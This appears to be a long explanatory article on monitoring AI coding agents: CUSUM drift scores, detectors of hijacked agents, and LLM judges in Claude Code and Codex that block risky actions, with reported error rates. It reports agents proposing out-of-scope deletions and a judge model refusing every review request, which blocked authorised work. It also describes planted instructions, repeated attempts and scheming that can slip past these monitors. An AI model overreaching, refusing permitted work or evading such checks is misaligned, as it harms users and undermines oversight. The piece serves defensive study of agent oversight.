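On average, CUSUM with a threshold of h = 5 raises fewer false alarms than the fixed cut-off and detects a rise of one standard deviation four times as fast. Raising h by one cuts false alarms by a factor of about 2.7 and adds only two checks to the average delay in detecting that rise. The fixed cut-off is slightly faster on average for jumps of three standard deviations or more, so many operators run both rules.

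These figures assume the operator watches only for increases. To detect decreases too, such as a drop in how often the agent asks a person for help, the operator needs a second running total, which halves the average run length to 465 checks.

A run length of 931 checks applies to one agent, so an operator who scores 1,000 agents daily should expect about 1.07 false alarms a day, or 392 a year. If the operator instead scores every action and each agent takes 100 actions a day, the same settings produce about 107 false alarms a day.

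The precision of the alarms, meaning the share that are real, depends on how often agents drift. If one of the 1,000 agents begins to drift each week, daily scoring with h = 5 gives 7.5 false alarms for every real one, a precision of 12%. With h = 7, the run length is about 7,000 checks, according to an approximation in Bourazas's slides, or one false alarm a week across the group. Precision rises to about 50%, but the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation grows from about ten days to fourteen.

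### Assumptions that agents break

The published run lengths assume that each score is independent of the last, which is rarely true for agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points out that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and that tool results feed into later steps. One unusual step therefore tends to lead to another, and a running total is very sensitive to such clusters. In an example from Bourazas, a rule with a nominal run length of 200 checks raises a false alarm every 38 checks if the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5.

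CUSUM also assumes the spread of the scores stays the same. If the standard deviation doubles while the average does not change, Bourazas's run length of 200 drops to about 15. An agent that takes on more varied work could therefore trigger alarms without behaving worse on average.

The baseline average is an estimate, and with 16 scores it is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If it is too low by that much, every later score looks slightly high. According to SAS's table, the average run length for k = 0.5 and h = 5 falls from 931 checks to 142.

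An operator can handle correlated scores by predicting each score from the previous ones and applying CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. Setting h by running the rule on a separate set of healthy sessions is also safer than taking it from a published table.

Even with a suitable h, the rule depends on the quality of the score. Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained invented claims, with thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. The fastest detector, which used CUSUM, caught 24% of the inventions, on average 11.5 tokens after they began. If each miss is counted as the longest possible delay, the detectors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Among the inventions caught, replacing a simple score with a better one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding CUSUM to the better score cut it by only another 4.5.

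### Learning from healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to agents at work. The study covers 2,823 runs of three small open models and one commercial model from Google. The tasks included research with search tools and gathering figures to report a total.

The monitor needs no examples of failure, because its small network learns from healthy runs to predict what the next step will look like. It uses three kinds of data: the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details such as the tool, the response time and any error. The more a step differs from the prediction, the higher its score. The monitor keeps a running total for each kind of data and uses the highest of the three to determine whether to raise an alarm. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

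Dubey set the threshold using a separate group of healthy runs, recording the highest total each run reached and usually choosing the value that only 5% of the runs exceeded. This controls the false-alarm rate for a whole run, so it already accounts for checking each run repeatedly.

Dubey then introduced faults partway through other runs. Detection varied widely across nine collections of runs:

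| Fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was best at catching faults that change what the agent does. If a search returns the wrong document, the agent may read it and continue as usual. Dubey added measures of the content itself, such as how closely a result matches the query, and detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59%.

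A running total also needs time to build up. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that scores each step by itself. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only nine points higher when three or fewer remained.

This became a serious problem on 1,882 trajectories that other researchers had collected. The AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake. The monitor caught 51% of the failures that left at least nine steps after that mistake.

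Dubey also compared the monitor with two simple fixed checks. One recalculates the agent's reported total from the figures its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On 120 runs of the same task, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. The two checks together caught 96% of failures with no false alarms.

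The comparison gives the checks an advantage, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the same runs. But they did nearly as well on 120 new runs, catching 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Their main limitation is that somebody must know in advance what a correct run contains. An operator can list the calls that an expense report requires, but a request to "clean up old branches" comes with no total to recalculate or list of required calls.

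An LLM judge had different weaknesses from the monitor. Dubey asked one of Google's Gemini models to assess a sample of labelled runs, and it caught 55% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught all 21 abrupt changes of goal but only 18% of the corrupted-content cases, while the monitor caught every corrupted-content case in the same collection.

### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey also tested whether an agent could recover from a failure once something had flagged it. Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there, and repeated this three times for each of 55 failed runs, with different instructions.

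| What the agent received after the rollback | Failed runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row matters because a language model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Naming the failed check nearly tripled the success rate, and this was the only improvement that remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several instructions. More detailed messages led to fewer recoveries than the name of the check alone, even though nearly half of them contained the correct total.

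Across all 120 runs, rollback with the name of the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. It turned 25 failures into successes and caused no correct runs to fail.

However, the fixed checks, not the CUSUM alarm, selected these runs. The checks had no false alarms, so the procedure never interfered with a correct run. The CUSUM monitor would have rolled back 11 of the 63 correct runs, and some of those might have gone wrong the second time.

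In a smaller test, Dubey ran 25 tasks with five kinds of fault, and every CUSUM alarm did trigger an attempted repair. The repairs worked well only after abrupt changes of goal, where four of five runs recovered. When a tool was broken, trying again gave the same broken result. The alarm was still useful for agents stuck in a loop, because the system could end those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

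### When attacks are rare

Dubey planted many of the failures, so they were more common than they would be in everyday use. Other tests of detectors have the same weakness. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. When test data mixed good and bad sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the sessions. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six included no test on data from another source.

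Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on detectors of hijacked agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The detectors examined the tool calls of finished sessions. Most of the data came from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial trajectories unrelated to the *Agent Drift* paper and its stability index.

One detector combined the tool counts and general features described earlier. Its AUROC was 0.879. At the threshold chosen during training, it caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of other sessions. If half the sessions were attacks, its precision would be 80%. If 2% were attacks, precision would be only 7.6%:

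0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

For every 1,000 sessions, a security team would receive 203 alerts, about 15 of them real, or 12.2 false alerts for each real one. If only one session in a thousand were an attack, precision would drop to 0.4%.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector sees. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases the data set deliberately made difficult. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can expect precision closer to 3.9%.

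A better detector, which also used the order of the tool calls, reached an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the same attack rate, but it caught fewer of the attacks (68.2%).

### New tools and new data

The detectors became much less reliable when agents used unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from the detectors during the test, while keeping the sessions the same. As the share of recognisable calls fell from 100% to zero, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for the detector that used the order of calls rose even more, from 4.5% to 73.7%.

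This happened because the combined detector was trained on data where every tool was familiar. A session with only new tools becomes a row of zeros, and the training data contained almost no such rows. The learned weights added a large fixed amount to the score of every such session, which pushed it towards "attack" whether it was harmless or not.

A detector that ignored tool names kept its AUROC of 0.830 throughout. The combined detector was better when it recognised all the tools, about equal when it recognised half, and worse below that. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely solved the problem for the detector that used the order of calls, keeping its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

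The performance of detectors trained on AgentDrift fell to the level of guessing (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52) on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. Detectors of the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo sessions, so the attacks in AgentDojo were detectable.

The detectors had probably learned quirks of the data they trained on. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but in 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no benign session. A text-based detector could score almost perfectly on either benchmark without learning much about how a hijacked agent behaves.

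Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, an LLM monitor from Meta that was not trained on either benchmark. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and decides whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. This makes it a judge rather than a drift score. With an open Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on that benchmark, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

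Even this monitor would mostly raise false alarms if attacks were rare. With the open model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones, so its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. With a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of benign ones, which would raise precision to 32% at the same attack rate. But on AgentDrift, the commercial version flagged 31.3% of benign sessions, and its precision fell to 5.4%.

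These differences make it risky to copy a threshold from a published test. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking it on the operator's own traffic first. Unlabelled local traffic helps only partly. When all the tools in a field of work were new, the combined detector wrongly flagged 50% to 72% of sessions. Setting the threshold from 200 unlabelled local sessions reduced the average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%.

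### Drift that does no harm

Harmless changes, such as adding a tool or replacing the agent's model, can trigger an alarm. Dubey fitted a monitor to one open model and used it on another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. After Dubey refitted it on healthy runs of the new model, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing agents, therefore requires a new baseline after every change of model version. The operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and builds a new one from test runs before letting the agent resume. This avoids a flood of false alarms but interrupts the agent at every model update. A new baseline also does not show that the new model's behaviour is acceptable, so somebody still has to review the test runs before they are used as the baseline.

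*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a way to focus that review. The operator gives the old and new versions the same test requests and records whether each version answers, declines, refers the request to a person or authorises an action. The drift score is the share of requests on which the two versions choose differently. If they differ on 40 of 500 requests, the score is 8%, and the operator has 40 cases to read, some of which may be improvements. The score cannot detect changes within the same type of outcome, such as when both versions answer but only the old one is right.

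Agents can also drift because they learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents updated their answers, although nothing was wrong. Agents that kept their old answers settled into a stable pattern, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

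A rolling baseline removed most of the false alarms, but it also absorbs lasting changes that matter, as with the gradually increasing deletions described earlier. CUSUM faces the same trade-off. With a fixed baseline, its total keeps growing as the agents learn, and with a rolling one, evidence stops accumulating once the baseline contains only behaviour from after the change. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces some version of it.

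### Harm without drift

CUSUM cannot detect harm that is already part of the baseline. If an agent has deleted shared branches since its first day, for example, the running total stays near zero however long the operator watches.

Harm can enter a baseline quickly. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations that required tracking something, such as warehouse stock. Each turn had one correct answer, and Şenol controlled the difficulty. When the models saw the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns.

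The signals that a monitor could use without knowing the answers barely reflected the collapse in accuracy. The models' reasoning remained fairly coherent, and repeated attempts at the same question became more alike. This fits Şenol's explanation that a model can settle on a wrong count and then reason consistently from it. Five types of detector, including CUSUM, gave no consistent early warning across models. The main version of the monitor averaged the latest 20 turns, so accuracy had already collapsed by the time it had its first full average. Giving the models a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

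Some failures don't change an agent's behaviour. Dubey examined 30 runs without planted faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and in three it made up a figure. The CUSUM monitor caught only one of the three invented figures. Across all the runs, it ranked failures no higher than healthy runs, and often lower. A five-line program that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven silent stops.

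Slow changes of goal also escaped detection, because each step looked much like the one before. Wrong but plausible values are even harder to detect. If a tool returns a price of $48 instead of $84, the agent still calls the same tools in the same order and writes the same kind of report, so only a comparison with another source of prices can expose the mistake.

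## How an LLM judge blocks an action

A blocking judge doesn't need a baseline of the agent's past behaviour, so it can stop an agent that has deleted shared branches since its first day. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a judge. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and has revised it several times since.

In the earlier example, the agent responds to the request to "clean up old branches" by proposing a shell command that would delete them from the shared server.

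### Rules that come before the judge

Fixed rules settle most actions before they reach the judge. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the current order of checks. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow a command, refuse it or ask the user about it. It then approves most read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder, except edits to protected files such as Git's own records. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the judge. Letting routine edits skip the judge saves time and carries little risk, because the user can review and undo them with Git.

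Listing the branches is read-only, so it needs no review. The deletion needs review unless one of the user's own rules covers it. Git deletes a branch on a server through its "push" command, which also uploads new work. A user who has pre-approved every command that begins with "git push" has therefore also pre-approved the deletion, and the judge does not review it.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, and a script can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends the broadest rules while auto mode is on, but narrower ones stay in force, and Anthropic warns that these can still allow a command with a destructive argument. An optional setting also sends pre-approved shell commands to the judge, which makes each one slower.

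Claude Code also has a fixed check for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. By default, these commands don't go to the judge either. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

### What the judge sees

The judge receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions, which users keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. It does not receive the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. For the branch deletion, it receives the words "clean up old branches" and the exact command, but not the agent's explanation of why the branches are safe to delete or the list the server returned.

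Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the judge into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which might mislead the judge as well as the agent. The judge can often make its decision without tool results. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the judge can block the upload without reading the file, because the user never asked for the upload.

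When Anthropic also showed the judge the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge got worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it or because a longer record is harder to read. The judge had its lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool results prevents the judge from checking facts. If a user asks the agent to delete every merged branch, the judge cannot tell whether the branches in the command have been merged. In Anthropic's example, an agent cancels "job abc123", and the judge cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

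Anthropic has since restored some of this evidence without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks Git for such work and passes the result to the judge. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

The judge relies on user messages, which causes a problem when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's session, so a deletion that the first agent came up with would look as if the user had authorised it. To prevent this, the judge also reviews the task before the second agent starts.

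Restrictions that the user states during a session can disappear too. If the user writes "don't push", the judge should block every push until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and the judge cannot enforce a ban if the message containing it is gone. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

### What the policy says about the deletion

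The policy is written in ordinary language. It requires the judge to assess what a command would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge assesses the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands together, the judge treats them as one action.

The judge then applies four kinds of rule in order:

1. Hard blocks apply even if the user asks for the action. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination falls into this category.
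2. Soft blocks cover destructive or risky actions that the user could authorise.
3. Exceptions lift soft blocks for routine cases.
4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft block, but only if the user described the exact action.

No hard block is likely to cover the branch deletion, but one soft block does, because it bans deleting a lasting resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. An exception lets the agent push to branches of the project it is working on, but it should not apply here, because this push would delete work instead of adding it. Only the user's intent could then permit the deletion, and "Clean up old branches" mentions neither the server nor any particular branch, so the judge should block the command. If the user had asked to delete two named branches from the server, the judge should allow it.

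This standard is deliberately strict. The user must have authorised an action, even if it serves their goal. For example, the policy treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission to make changes.

Anthropic revises the policy often. In March 2026 it had just over twenty default block rules, while the current documentation lists more than forty kinds of blocked action. Some rules have been loosened, such as the March ban on uploading straight to a project's main branch, which the current policy normally allows. An organisation can add its own rules and list the servers and storage it trusts. By default, the judge treats only the project folder and the servers already set up for that project when the session began as trusted.

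### Two stages and their error rates

The judge decides in up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same evidence again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Otherwise, the action runs.

This arrangement saves money because most actions need only the one-token answer. The second stage also costs less than a separate review would, because only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of its earlier processing.

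Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026, when the judge ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can either release them or keep them blocked. It therefore lowers the false-block rate but raises the miss rate. It released about 95% of the flagged acceptable actions, along with about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged leaks.

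The first stage alone would make the agent very slow to work with. If errors were independent, a session with 100 acceptable actions would almost certainly include a false block at the first stage's error rate of 8.5%. With both stages, the rate falls to 0.4% and the chance of a false block in that session falls to 33%. The second stage also makes each block more likely to be correct. If one action in a thousand were overeager, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the final blocks.

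The 0.4% figure may understate how often the judge wrongly blocks the actions it reviews. Anthropic describes the 10,000 actions as tool calls by its own employees. If they include file reads and other actions that skip the judge, the false-block rate among the actions it reviewed must be higher.

The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is much less certain than the rate for synthetic leaks because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the judge missed nine. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for synthetic leaks is about 4% to 7%, although this covers only sampling error and not the difference between synthetic and real leaks.

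The 52 cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The first-stage figure of 6.6% works out to 3.4 of the 52 cases, which is not a whole number, so it may be an average over several runs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The judge could make the same mistake with the branch deletion, because "clean up old branches" sounds like consent. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

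Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully read every request. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### After a block

When the judge blocks the deletion, the command doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. The agent could then delete only the old branches on the user's own machine, if the user's request allows that, or list the branches on the server and ask which ones to delete.

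In most sessions, the agent now receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", as the reason for the block. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, the reason may be broader, such as "Destructive or Unwanted Actions". A name alone may be enough for the agent to change course. In Dubey's rollback experiment, the name of the failed check helped agents more than a detailed error message, although those agents were correcting mistakes in reports, not looking for safer commands.

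A block doesn't end the session, so the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block. A false block can still change the outcome, though. If the user wanted the server branches deleted and the agent deletes only the local ones, the user may not notice until later.

A record of blocks alone does not show how many were correct. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the judge is useful, but a judge that wrongly blocked many actions could produce the same figure.

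### The limit on repeated blocks

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code then asks the user to approve the next action, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users cannot change either limit.

The limit matters because each new attempt gives a harmful action another chance to get through. Suppose an agent keeps trying different ways to delete the branches, and each has an independent 17% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 43% within three attempts and 98% within twenty. The real chances are probably lower, because a judge that blocks one version of a command is likely to block a similar one.

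In practice, false blocks cluster. If nobody has told the judge that a company's storage server is trusted, it may block every upload there. Three false blocks in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if each block were independent, when a false-block rate of 0.4% would give a probability of less than one in ten million. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the judge lacks this kind of information. Three in a row are a good reason to involve a person, but they do not show that the agent is misbehaving.

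The limit of twenty total blocks covers agents that alternate between blocked and harmless actions, because they might never receive three blocks in a row. False blocks can also reach this limit in a very long session. If 0.4% of acceptable actions are wrongly blocked, this would take about 5,000 acceptable actions on average.

The limit on repeated blocks has much less effect in unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try again. Operators who want repeated blocks to end an unattended run have to set that up separately.

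### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets the agent change files in its working folder, except Git's own records, and gives its commands no network access. Codex requests approval when an action needs to cross the boundary. If Auto-review is on, a second agent decides instead of a person.

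Deleting branches from the server requires network access, so the reviewer would see that command. Deleting a branch on the user's own machine would also need approval, because it changes Git's records. But the agent could delete an ordinary file in its working folder without review.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how this works with figures from OpenAI's internal use:

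| Of 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Agent continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Only three of the 720 requests interrupted somebody under Auto-review, whereas all of them would have under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the work and on how the operator sets up the sandbox.

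The reviewer weighs how risky an action is against how clearly the user authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. It can approve a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and the action doesn't match any ban. It always denies critical-risk actions. The branch deletion would probably count as high-risk with weak authorisation, which should lead to a denial.

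Unlike Claude Code's judge, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that it rarely does. This access gives the reviewer a better chance of finding out whether a branch has been merged, but also exposes it to persuasive explanations from the agent and to instructions planted in tool results. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, more attacks using planted instructions succeeded against Codex with Auto-review than against Claude Code with auto mode, but the agents themselves also differed.

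After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must either continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The second limit serves the same purpose as Claude Code's total of twenty, but it depends on how often denials occur, so a few scattered false blocks in a long turn will not trigger it.

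### What the 99.1% approval rate means

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. It is tempting to conclude that the false-block rate was 0.9%. But a denial can be right or wrong, and an approval rate does not distinguish between the two:

share denied = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

The approval rate doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would have a rate of 100%. If every request was acceptable, all the denials were mistakes and the false-block rate was 0.9%. If 1% of the requests were unacceptable and the reviewer caught 90% of them, those correct denials account for all of the 0.9%, and the false-block rate was zero.

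The sample consisted of requests that users had already approved, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them. The 0.9% therefore measures how often the reviewer disagreed with the users, and the reviewer may have been right in some of those cases.

Trębacz and colleagues also report an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions. This mostly reflects the sandbox, since about 93% of actions never reached the reviewer.

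Neither figure is directly comparable with Claude Code's 0.4%. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, while Claude Code's judge also checks many ordinary shell commands. Checking a larger share of routine actions would tend to lower a judge's false-block rate, even if the judge were no better at assessing difficult ones.

### What the reviewer catches

Everyday traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured recall mainly on synthetic cases:

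| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitors | 96.1% |

The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% matters for the branch example because the wider test includes destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, part of the gap comes from disagreement about the labels.

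The MonitoringBench figure uses an easier standard. The reviewer gets credit if it would deny any action in a trajectory, so it can miss several harmful steps and still succeed. Codex's 90.3% for overeager actions is hard to compare with Claude Code's 83%, because the Codex cases were synthetic and the Claude Code cases were real. Claude Code's uncertainty range, about 70% to 91%, also includes 90.3%. All the Codex figures predate OpenAI's July 2026 change to the reviewer's prompt.

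Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. Claude Code similarly does not review file edits inside the project folder.

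### Doubtful cases and missing verdicts

A judge's designer must decide whether it should block an action when the evidence is unclear. Claude Code's judge usually does. For example, if the agent proposes to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the judge cannot see what the variable contains, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path or the user names it. The block causes little disruption because the agent can easily supply the missing information.

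Blocking is less attractive when nobody can easily resolve the doubt. For example, if the judge cannot determine whether a code repository is public, it doesn't block an upload for that reason alone, because doing so could stop a lot of ordinary work. Instead, it applies its other rules about the content.

Sometimes the judge gives no verdict, because its model is overloaded, its answer is unreadable or the conversation is too long. Both products generally block the action when this happens, which engineers call failing closed. Failing open would instead let every action through whenever the judge broke down, and an attacker could exploit this by causing the breakdown.

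Failing closed means a fault in the judge can stop the agent's work. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent retry after a temporary fault. If the conversation is too long for a check that Claude Code runs itself, an interactive session may ask the user instead. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, the turn can end after ten responses in a row without a verdict, which stops the agent from retrying forever.

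The agent also needs a different message when the judge returns no verdict than when it blocks an action. If the agent took a timeout as a judgement that deleting the branches was dangerous, it might abandon a legitimate task. Codex therefore tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Claude Code gives a similar explanation when a separate safety filter refuses the judge's request, and it doesn't count these refusals towards the limit on repeated blocks.

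### Who can override a block

In Claude Code, the user can override a soft block by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't named the branch. Each approval normally covers one action, so permission to delete two branches doesn't cover deleting others later. The user can also select a blocked command from a list of recent blocks and let the agent retry it, but the judge checks it again.

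Codex similarly lets the user pick a recent denial and approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees this approval but can still deny the action if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of denial.

The agent must not be able to grant itself an exception. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent cannot lift that ban by deciding for itself that the review is complete. Claude Code also ignores auto mode rules stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own permissions.

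In Claude Code, a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft block. An organisation that wants a ban its own staff cannot lift therefore needs a hard block or a fixed rule that applies before the judge. A hard block still depends on the judge recognising the action. A fixed rule avoids that dependence, but it may match only the literal text of a command. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" won't apply if the agent puts an option between the two words.

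## How often judges are wrong about agents

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the judges in three coding products: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each agent carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs on shared computers, restarting services, deleting leftover files and cleaning up branches. The judges approved most of the out-of-scope actions, meaning those that named an object the agent was not allowed to change, and also blocked some authorised ones:

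| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's judge blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. The judges in Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. So on these tasks, a block was very weak evidence that an action was out of scope.

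Each judge reviewed only its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions, more than the other two agents combined.

The agents overreached mostly when requests were vague. If the request named the object to change, they proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of tasks. If it gave only a range of tickets (numbered work items) and left out the word "my", they did so in 31% to 75% of tasks, depending on the product.

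### Stronger models and more information

Yang and colleagues checked whether better models would make fewer mistakes. They sent each product's recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. (The starting counts differ from the table because the original judges did not always repeat their verdicts.)

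When a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed actions in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the model was no better at judging the actions. It refused all 197 requests to carry out the second stage of the review. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so it blocked good and bad actions alike. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

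Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under one procedure. Miss rates for out-of-scope actions ranged from 29% to 87%. The configuration that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

Giving the models more information did not reduce misses overall either. When they could also read earlier tool results and see each object's current owner and status, the average miss rate rose from 58% to 59%, although false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 36% to 53%.

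### When nobody stated the rule

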